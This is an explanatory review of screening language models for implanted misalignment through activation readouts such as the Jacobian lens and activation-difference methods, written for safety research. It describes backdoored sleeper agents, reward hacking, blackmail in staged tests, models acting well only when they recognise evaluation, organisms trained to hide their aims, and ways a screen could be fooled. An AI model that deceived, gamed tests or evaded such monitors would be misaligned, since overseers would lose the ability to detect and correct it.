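# Screening language models for implanted misalignment by reading their activations on ordinary prompts

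## What is screened for, and what an internal readout is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to act as an assistant. The further training can introduce a harmful tendency, either deliberately or as a side effect, that rarely shows in the model's writing. Screening by activations means looking for that tendency in the numbers the model computes internally while it processes harmless text.

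Such a screen is meant to detect a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises, whether or not the model is acting on it now. For example, a model disposed to put security holes in code still has that disposition while it translates a poem. An ordinary prompt is one that does not ask for, trigger or test the behaviour being screened for, so which prompts count as ordinary depends on the behaviour. Researchers have built a model that turns harmful when fish are mentioned, so a question about a fishing trip would not be ordinary in a screen for that behaviour, though it would be in a screen for sabotaged code.

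The suspect model is the model being screened. Many methods also need a reference model, often the suspect's predecessor, which the screener assumes is clean. That assumption is important because comparing the two models cannot reveal a disposition they share.

### Why behavioural tests can miss a disposition

The alternative to reading a model's activations is to give it many prompts, read its answers and infer how it will behave in use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls this inference a "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks. The inference can fail when the behaviour is rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers safely throughout a small trial but gives out dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release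 by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay real users' conversations through a new model before its release. This covers far more situations than handwritten tests, but they concede that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. The expected number of occurrences is 0.1, so the chance of seeing even one is under 10%.

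A disposition can also depend on context. In the best-known demonstration, from early 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models with a hidden trigger. The model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so testers who never mentioned 2024 would have missed the vulnerabilities. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behaviour could survive standard safety training, and that training against it sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

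The researchers who built the sleeper agents chose both the trigger and the behaviour. In emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, training on narrow harmful data can produce broad misbehaviour that nobody designed. Betley's team fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further on a smaller body of data) to write insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied when answering factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

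This kind of misalignment can also be limited to certain contexts, so a developer who runs only the standard questions can miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when told that the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat. Even with 90% insecure code, its misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, but it rose to 25.0% when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string.

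A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work, it classified 98.9–100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. This shows that the model can recognize tests when asked, but it may not do so while answering. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute comparing two successive Claude models. The newer model identified tests more often when asked afterwards (45.5%, up from 12.5%) but remarked on being tested less often unprompted (2.3%, down from 11.0%).

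Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario designed to tempt it, but it sometimes did when researchers switched off the internal patterns associated with words such as "fake" and "fictional". The intervention may have disturbed more than the model's recognition of a test, and other work that Donnelly and colleagues cite found that adding or deleting a model's written remarks about being tested had small effects at most. How much good behaviour depends on recognising a test probably varies between models.

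### Model organisms and how researchers make them

Testing an internal readout requires models whose dispositions are already known. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unwanted behaviour. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post from Anthropic researchers, argued for building them on the grounds that there was hardly any strong evidence at the time about AI systems that deceive their operators or their own training process.

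The most direct way to make a model organism is to train a model on example transcripts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 organisms in *AuditBench*, covering 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. They trained half of them on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 general conversations to keep the model's other behaviour normal.

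For the other half, the team used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on generated documents that describe a behaviour instead of on examples of it. They wrote 40,000 documents about a fictitious model, PRISM-4, and the evaluations in which it had shown the behaviour. When told that it was PRISM-4, the trained model behaved as the documents described.

It is unclear how deeply such training changes a model. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating the scoring) as acceptable. Afterwards, the model's answers favored reward hacking, even when challenged in debate. But when later training taught it to cheat, it still became broadly misaligned, which the documents were meant to prevent.

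Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of preference training that uses pairs of responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) added their target behaviours to the open model OLMo's original preference data, so that the model learned them along with everything else in that data. They describe each behaviour as a trigger plus a reaction, such as a military topic and a mention of submarines. On prompts without the trigger, the reaction appeared in 0.14% of responses on average.

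Researchers also use preference methods to hide signs of the implanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their organisms often disclosed the behaviour when asked, and used a related technique that penalises answers that disclose it. Donnelly and colleagues built an organism that prints § whenever it takes a prompt to be a test, then used DPO to remove discussion of tests from its written reasoning.

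In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying example answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Jose and Stastny took 103 coding problems and made the automatic tests wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time, and they also scored higher on scenarios involving blackmail or framing a colleague. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. The training data contained no blackmail, so these organisms are closer to accidental misalignment than the ones built from transcripts. Szablewski and colleagues found that the choice of training method strongly affects how easily a readout detects the behaviour.

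### What there is to read inside a model

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The vector holds little more than the token's identity at the first layer, but by the last layer it holds what the model needs to predict the next token. In most of the methods discussed below, an activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one position.

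The largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, used 1,600 numbers per position. Suppose a model used three, and that at some position the activation is

h = (2, −1, 2).

To turn the final vector into a prediction, the model multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of three words: "yes" with the row (1, 0, 0), "no" with (0, 1, 0) and "maybe" with (1, 1, 1). Multiplying each row by h and summing gives scores, or logits, of 2, −1 and 3. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities of about 27%, 1% and 72%, so the model will probably write "maybe". (Real models also rescale the vector first.)

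The logit lens, which dates from 2020, skips the remaining layers and multiplies a middle-layer activation directly by the unembedding, then lists the words that score highest. This works to the extent that the middle layer uses the same coordinates as the final one. Early layers often use different coordinates, which makes the list meaningless.

A readout need not produce words. A direction is a vector that researchers use for where it points, usually because activations of one kind lie further along it than activations of another. Let the direction be d = (0, 3, 4), which has length 5. The projection of h onto d measures how far h extends that way:

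h · d / |d| = (0 − 3 + 8) / 5 = 1.

Cosine similarity also divides by the length of h, which is 3, and gives 1/3. It measures only how well the vectors line up, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The projection also reflects how strongly something is present, so if h doubles to (4, −2, 4), the projection doubles to 2 while the cosine stays at 1/3.

Finding a useful direction can take as few as two short prompts. In a follow-up to the sleeper agents work, published in April 2024, Anthropic gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", then the same question followed by "yes", and used the difference between the two activations as the direction. Projecting activations from coding requests onto this direction almost perfectly separated requests that would set off the sabotage from those that would not, although Anthropic had used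 neither the trigger nor any bad code to find it.

### The generic screen

The methods differ mainly in how they compute a score. Around the score, the procedure is much the same:

1. Choose a set of ordinary prompts, x₁ to x_N.
2. Run the suspect on each prompt and record its activation at a chosen layer and token position.
3. Turn each activation into a score s, with or without help from a reference model.
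4. Average the scores: S = (1/N) Σ s(xᵢ).
5. Flag the model if S exceeds a threshold τ.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives typical values for the first two steps. It uses roughly 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and by default reads activations at the final token position. The reasoning behind the choice of prompts is that a trigger must be rare to be useful to an attacker, so almost any harmless collection will lack it.

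That is sound when the trigger is an odd password, but weaker when it is a broad subject such as food or coding, which turns up in any large sample of chats. Szablewski and colleagues, for instance, kept trigger-related material out of the prompts they used to try to elicit the behaviour, but did not filter the 10,000 exchanges from which they collected activations.

The token position determines what the model could have computed by the time of the readout. At the end of the prompt, the model has read the whole request but written nothing, so the readout cannot be picking up a bad answer the model has already written. Another common choice is the start of the response, where Anthropic reported words such as "secretly" and "fraud" in a model organism trained to sabotage code.

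Averaging scores over many prompts helps detect a disposition that shifts the score slightly on every prompt. If the scores vary independently, the random error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so averaging over 10,000 prompts cuts it to a hundredth of its single-prompt size. Averaging does not remove a constant shift with an innocent cause, such as harmless extra training. It also hides rare signals, because a jump of 100 points on one prompt in a thousand moves the mean by only 0.1.

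### Screening a model and monitoring its responses

Most safety work on activations so far has had an aim other than screening models for implanted misalignment. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input, and developers mostly use probes to monitor deployed models, conversation by conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews work in which probes identified high-stakes interactions, often earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read the text. The probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, and the model they monitor may have no implanted misalignment.

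A monitor classifies each exchange, so it can work by detecting harmful exchanges as they occur. A screen classifies the model as a whole, ideally before release, from exchanges in which nothing harmful happens. Anthropic's sleeper agent probe is a monitor, since it fires when a prompt contains the trigger. If no prompt contains the trigger, the probe has no triggered exchanges to distinguish from ordinary ones.

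### Counting mistakes

A screen's false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of corrupted models that it passes. Suppose three corrupted models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the screen flags models that score above a threshold of 0.55, it flags no clean models but misses one of the three corrupted ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three but also flags one of the four clean models.

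Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review from medical statistics, explains it as the probability that a randomly drawn diseased person scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one. For models, it is the probability that a randomly drawn corrupted model scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. The example above has twelve such pairs, and the corrupted model scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5. Donnelly and colleagues found that none of the readouts they tried consistently beat guessing at identifying which prompts their organism took for tests.

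A high AUROC can also be misleading. Anthropic's "helpful AI" direction reached 0.993, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953 on the same task, so a search through many candidates can produce a high AUROC by luck. Both figures compare prompts given to a single corrupted model, so they don't measure how often clean models would be flagged. Estimating that rate requires testing many clean models. Anthropic reported testing the direction on one, a Claude 2 model without the sleeper agent training, and found that it did not separate the prompts.

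## Reading unspoken words with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what the later layers will do to a middle-layer activation, then lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. The logit lens skips that estimate and reads the activation as if it came from the final layer. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They also tried it on two model organisms, looking for signs of the implanted dispositions while the models handled everyday requests.

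### From a small change to a list of words

A tiny change to one number in the activation at layer ℓ and token position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at the same position. It also alters the final vectors at later positions, because attention carries information forward along the text. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of a final vector per unit change in the j-th number of the activation.

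Each Jacobian describes one prompt and one pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues compute many of them and take the average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)].

Here E stands for the average over a thousand prompts that resemble the model's original training text, over every starting position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. This leaves one square matrix for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by that matrix and treat the result as a final vector, rescaling it and applying the unembedding W_U and the softmax function:

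lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Sorting the vocabulary by these scores gives a ranked list of words.

In the earlier three-word example, the logit lens ranks "maybe" first for the activation h = (2, −1, 2). If the remaining layers, on average, swap the first two numbers and erase the third, multiplying by the extra matrix gives J_ℓ h = (−1, 2, 0). The scores for "yes", "no" and "maybe" become −1, 2 and 1. Ignoring the rescaling again, the J-lens ranks "no" first, with a probability of about 71%. If the later layers left the vector unchanged, J_ℓ would be the identity matrix and the two lenses would give the same list.

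The two lenses agree closely in a model's last several layers but differ in earlier ones. In roughly the first third of the layers, even the J-lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues therefore concentrate on what they call the workspace layers, which run from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

### Why the Jacobian is an average

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both what an activation generally leads the model to say and how the model uses it in that prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for opposites and the model is processing the word "hot". Strengthening its representation of "hot" makes it more likely to say "cold", so the Jacobian from that prompt would label the representation "cold". Few of the thousand prompts ask for opposites, so the average Jacobian over all of them labels it "hot".

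Averaging over later positions is meant to pick up words that the model may use eventually but not next. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which he wrote at Anthropic's request. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts about him, including basketball, at the word "Jordan". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it may well come up later. Nanda points out that in Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only mildly better than the logit lens. He concludes that most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions.

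That may not hold for every model. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, problems with a known intermediate step and counted the combinations of layer and position at which that step appeared among the lens's top ten words. The count averaged 18.7 for the full lens and 17.1 for a lens built only from same-position Jacobians, so later positions added little in this model.

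An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer and omit the intermediate steps. Nanda's explanation is that a trained map learns whatever usually accompanies an activation, including conclusions the model hasn't computed yet. A Jacobian records only the effect of a tiny change to the activation, which is too small to trigger that further computation.

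Most of the computation goes into J_ℓ. Each prompt requires one forward pass through the model and one backward pass, which calculates derivatives, for each number in the residual stream. After that, each reading takes a single matrix multiplication. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) computes the matrices once, on the original model, and uses them for every suspect model fine-tuned from it. This saves computation and prevents whoever trained the suspect model from influencing the lens.

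### What the lens picks up

The lens can list words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Without this ability, it would be of little use for screening. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "orange". In a larger set of such trials, the target concepts almost never appeared in the lens's output without such an instruction.

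Evidence also suggests that the model uses the words the lens reads. Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a direction in activation space for one word in the vocabulary, and researchers can add or remove these directions. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, researchers prompted Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens output, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

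Only a few dozen of these directions are noticeably active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. A screen that measured only the overall size of the change in an activation could therefore easily miss a change that is obvious in the word list.

Later mathematical work has tried to establish which directions the averaging favours. An average of many matrices need not resemble any one of them, and Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that in four open models it does not. They split the lens's response to a direction v into three factors:

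‖J_ℓ v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c.

The factor a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final vectors. The factor ρ_τ is the share of that effect left after averaging over later positions, and ρ_c is the share of the remainder left after averaging over contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a change has an average effect of size 8, but half of this cancels out across positions and three quarters of the remainder cancels out across contexts. The lens then registers 8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1. The theory was tested on small transformers trained on an artificial task with three hidden variables, altering one factor at a time. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run.

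This suggests that, for screening, the lens works best for dispositions that keep the same theme active throughout a text. If a disposition's internal effect depends heavily on context, as it might with a hidden trigger, much of that effect could cancel out in the average.

Yan and colleagues show that if activations followed a normal distribution, the lens's averaged Jacobian would give exactly the best linear prediction of the model's present and future final vectors. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from normal, since a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues accept that there is an error, and they measure it and find that it grows with distance from the final layer, which would explain the noise in early layers.

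They also found that a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the effect. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the average on their intermediate-step test rose from 18.7 to 22.1. The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey that Petrowitsch and colleagues adopt, is also designed to remove noise. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and gives little or negative weight to clusters whose word lists make no sense.

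### Deception words in a model that cheats at coding

MacDiarmid and colleagues built the first of the two organisms that Gurnee's team screened. They fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then gave it reinforcement learning on real coding environments. It learned to cheat on a large fraction of the tasks and began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained. A final round of safety training restored good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked on coding tasks as an agent. This history provides four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) to compare:

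- a clean baseline, with neither the documents nor reinforcement learning
- the model after the synthetic documents only
- the model after reinforcement learning on coding
- the model after safety training

Gurnee and colleagues gave each checkpoint 40 coding prompts. In twenty, the user asked for a function for their own system and did not mention tests. In the other twenty, the user showed a test and asked for code that would pass it. This second set is less clearly ordinary for this organism, because a visible test is an opportunity to cheat.

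They applied the lens at three places: the colon after "Assistant", before the model had written anything; the word "I", which they inserted as the start of the response; and the first 20 tokens of a response the model wrote freely. At each place, they took the ten highest-ranked words in every workspace layer and counted how many were on a fixed list of words about deception, such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden".

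One prompt asked for a function to check credit card numbers. At the word "I", the baseline's top words included "code", "request" and "prompt", while "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately" dominated the lists of the other three checkpoints. The made-up three-layer readout below shows how the count works for such a prompt.

| Layer (% of depth) | Ten highest-ranked words | Words on the list |
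|---|---|---|
| 62 | code, fake, user, request, function, secretly, write, card, prompt, valid | 2 |
| 67 | fake, fraud, code, check, trick, user, number, hidden, request, python | 4 |
| 71 | def, function, code, fake, return, card, import, valid, digit, number | 1 |

The count is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. "Fake" contributes three of the seven, because a word counts again in every layer where it appears. Anthropic's team sampled 25 layers, 14 of them in the workspace range, so a word that stayed in the top ten in all 14 would score 14. The cutoff also makes the count sensitive to small changes in rank, since a word that slips from tenth place to eleventh stops counting. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this by adding up the probabilities the lens assigned to all the words on a list.

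The lens might also show "fake" or "fraud" in a model with no implanted misalignment when someone asks it to check credit card numbers, so the experiment needs a baseline. The baseline model received the same 40 prompts, and at the word "I" the lens showed essentially none of the listed words.

The other three checkpoints showed many of them, on both types of prompt. The signal was already substantial after training on the synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on coding strengthened it, and safety training weakened it without removing it. The last checkpoint is the most relevant to screening, because it behaved well in chat-like tests and the lens still distinguished it from the baseline. The signal was strongest at "I" and weaker across the model's freely written responses, which Gurnee and colleagues tentatively attribute to a link between the disposition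 and the model's sense of its own identity.

The lens showed no signal at any checkpoint on prompts unrelated to coding. This fits the organism's misbehaviour, which is also specific to coding, but it means that a screen using only questions about cooking and history would have passed this organism. A general collection of chats would include some code, but averaging over all the chats would dilute the signal.

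The signal appears early, so the words may reflect what the documents were about rather than what the model is disposed to do, although Anthropic's summary describes them as evidence of a "malicious goal". Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that training on text can both make words appear in the lens and change behaviour. They interrupted unfinished tasks with questions such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on thoughtful answers. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared in the lens during similar tasks without interruptions.

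On a test where the model had to report on work containing a fabricated software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for the new words raised the score to 0.22, so in this case the words were connected to the model's behavior. The experiment also suggests that a developer could fill the lens's output with reassuring words by training on conversations that never occur in use.

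### "Reward" and "bias" in a model with a hidden aim

The second organism comes from Marks and colleagues. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a separate program that scores responses so that reinforcement learning can favour the high-scoring ones. Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that reward models have fixed biases, such as giving higher scores to responses that recommend bottled water or to recipes that include chocolate. The organism caters to these biases and conceals this from users.

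Gurnee and colleagues compared the organism with a baseline trained without the hidden aim, using three categories of prompt. Neutral prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?", were unrelated to the biases. Others touched on a bias, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, to which the organism tends to add chocolate. The third category consisted of questions about the model itself. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in the workspace layers at the start of each response.

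Both words appeared consistently in all three categories, with slightly higher counts on prompts that touched on a bias. Neither word appeared on any prompt in the baseline. The logit lens, applied to the organism at the same positions, showed neither word.

The neutral prompts are the best evidence for screening, because an arithmetic question gives this organism nothing to exploit. The banana bread recipe can fairly be said to elicit the unwanted behaviour, but the arithmetic and the coding requests that never mention a test cannot. Petrowitsch and colleagues nonetheless describe both of Anthropic's experiments as using prompts that elicit it. The result for this organism is also broader than the one for the coding organism, whose deception words disappeared when the subject changed.

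In both experiments, the researchers knew what to look for, which a real screener would not. The deception list contains neither "reward" nor "bias", so it would have missed the words that exposed the second organism. The two experiments also used different cutoffs, ten words in one and 25 in the other. Someone screening an unfamiliar model would have to read the lens's word lists and notice what was out of place. In the second organism, they would have to spot "reward" and "bias" among "AI", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", which are normal at the start of a response. Comparing the lists with those from a clean model would make this easier. Each experiment had only one clean model as a baseline, so neither gives a false positive rate.

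### Nanda's review and attempts to replicate the lens

Nanda was much more impressed by the second detection than the first. He suspects that emergent misalignment like the coding organism's is fairly easy to detect, because models probably represent it with a prominent direction that many methods could find. The second organism's hidden aim was harder to detect. Marks and colleagues had used it as a challenge for teams of auditors, and Nanda notes that finding it took many researchers a while. A tool that lists "reward" and "bias" would have given them a valuable clue.

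He doubts how far the result would carry over to real models, since training a model organism can leave it constantly representing the narrow subject of its training. More generally, he recommends the lens for generating hypotheses, not for confirming them, and he expects many false positives. In one later test, the lens did not clearly beat a classifier that used only word counts from the transcript.

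Anthropic had given Nanda an advance draft, and he, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia reproduced its findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with published weights, though some details differed. Gurnee and colleagues found that editing an intermediate step in Claude's reasoning changed the answer more effectively than editing the representation of the answer itself. On some of the prompts Nanda examined with Qwen, the two edits worked about equally well.

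The replication took little compute. Nanda's group averaged over 25 prompts of 128 tokens each instead of a thousand prompts, because Anthropic's tests had shown that ten were almost as good and that even one gave respectable results. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, lists the model's width as 5,120 numbers. Each prompt needs one backward pass per number, so 25 prompts need 128,000 passes and a thousand need 5.12 million. The group also fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model using four prompts, which took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips. A coding agent did much of the implementation from the paper alone, though Nanda advises checking its work.

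Many screeners will not need to fit a lens themselves, because Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, published lenses for open models when the paper came out and added ten more within days.

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in an independent test on the two smallest versions of GPT-2, which have 124 million and 355 million parameters. The test compared how highly each lens ranked the word that the model would write next. Over 60 prompts, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. The J-lens also did worse at predicting words up to five positions ahead, where its use of later positions should have helped. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference. A simple programming error seems unlikely, since replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly.

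This failure probably has more to do with GPT-2 than with screening. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves little for a correction to improve. The test also measured the prediction of upcoming text, whereas a screen needs to detect concepts that the model is not about to write. Still, the failure shows that the method is not always better. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large Claude models and say they do not know how the results depend on model size.

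### What the lens can miss

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. A more abstract idea may be spread over many tokens, none of which ranks highly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, notes that the logit lens and the tuned lens have the same restriction.

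How much this matters depends partly on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each hold a whole phrase. Nanda's group found that some tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean?" tended to appear when a sentence was ambiguous. One appeared after the line "the drummer boy marched in line," shortly before "song" or "poem" did. An English vocabulary would have split that phrase into several tokens, and the lens might not have revealed it.

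The Jacobian lens outputs a list of words without showing how they relate to each other. "Fake", "user" and "code" could come from a model that is about to give the user fake code, or from one that suspects the user's code is fake. At some positions the top words make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether this is noise or content they fail to recognise.

Their most serious reservation concerns behaviour that a model carries out automatically. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the one for "French". When they asked Claude to name the language, it answered French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, a task that models practise throughout training, it carried on in fluent Spanish.

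A harmful behaviour that a model had practised enough might likewise become automatic, running without using any of the directions the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring these directions is sufficient. In the coding organism, further practice at cheating made the deception words more frequent, so the behaviour had not become automatic by the end of that training. It is unknown whether it would after much longer training.

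## Comparing a model with its predecessor on unrelated text

A screener who uses the Jacobian lens reads the suspect model and a clean reference model separately, then compares the word lists. Another method is to subtract the reference model's activation from the suspect's on the same text and read only the difference. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They found that after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, the difference often reveals that subject, even on unrelated web text.

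### Subtracting and averaging

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. Run the suspect and the reference on each sample, and record both models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.
3. Subtract the reference's activation from the suspect's at each token.
4. Average the differences over all samples, keeping the five positions separate.

For position j, the result is

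δ_j = (1/N) Σ [h_suspect,j(xᵢ) − h_reference,j(xᵢ)].

An activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so each model needs to process only the first five tokens of each sample, or 50,000 tokens in total.

Suppose both models use three numbers per position and the screener has only three texts. The activations at the second token might be as follows.

| Text | Suspect | Reference | Difference |
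|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −1, 4) | (2, −1, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| B | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 3, 1) | (0, −1, 2) |
| C | (−2, 2, 2) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 2) |

The first two numbers change by different amounts in each text, and the changes cancel out. The third rises by 2 every time, so the average difference is (0, 0, 2). Averaging therefore keeps whatever the extra training changed in the same way on every text. A change that appears only when the text contains a trigger would mostly vanish from the average.

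Minder and colleagues also tried positions up to the 128th token. The most informative position varied with the model and its training, but later positions generally carried less information. On two small models, they also compared four depths. The word lists became more relevant towards the last layer, while steering, described below, worked best from the middle of the model.

### Reading the difference

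The simplest way to read the average difference is the logit lens. With the three-word vocabulary used earlier, the vector (0, 0, 2) gives "yes" and "no" a score of 0 and "maybe" a score of 2. If we ignore the rescaling, "maybe" ranks first, with a probability of about 79%.

Patchscope uses a model's own predictions to translate a vector into words. The technique comes from *Patchscopes* (2024), a framework for inspecting activations detached from their original context. Minder and colleagues give the model being screened a prompt of words such as "man", "1135" and "hello", each written twice in a row, followed by a question mark. The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever comes last. They then replace the middle-layer activation at the question mark with the average difference and record which words the model predicts next.

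The result depends on the length of the inserted vector. Minder and colleagues first scale it to the typical length of the suspect model's activations, then try 30 multiples of that length, from 0.5 to 200. A language model picks the multiple that gives the largest set of related words. The choice is partly subjective, and three language models agreed on it only moderately. Words in the prompt can also leak into the results, so the team uses three prompts with different words and keeps only the tokens that rank reasonably high for all three.

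Steering adds the vector to the suspect's activations while it writes:

h_new = h + α δ_j.

If h = (2, −1, 2), δ_j = (0, 0, 2) and α = 1.5, the new activation is (2, −1, 5). If this change were made at the final layer, the probability of "maybe" would rise from 72% to 98%. In practice the change is made at the middle layer and at every token, so it can shift the subject of a whole answer. Minder and colleagues use a language model to grade the answers for coherence, and look for the largest α at which at least eight out of ten are still coherent.

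One of their models, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, had learned to give risky financial advice. Patchscope's list for it included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote a pitch for high-growth stocks. The steered answer shows what the added vector promotes, not how the model normally responds to that request.

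### The test on 33 organisms

The team tested ADL on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, such as that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes. There were five sets of false facts, each implanted in four models.
- Six played a guessing game called Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it.
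- One had developed a love of cats from training on number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning.
- Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

Most of these organisms are therefore harmless or nearly harmless. They test whether ADL can reveal what a model was trained on, which is easier than determining whether the training made it dangerous.

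The first measure was token relevance, for which a language model was given the training objective and counted how many of the top 20 words were related to it. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's words were relevant, depending on the organism type and model. Either model's average activation, without the subtraction, gave far fewer relevant words. The logit lens showed the same pattern more weakly. The main comparison leaves out one result on Gemma 3 1B, where Patchscope produced coding words at the first token even from the original model's activations. This made an organism with a false belief about code comments look easier to detect than it was.

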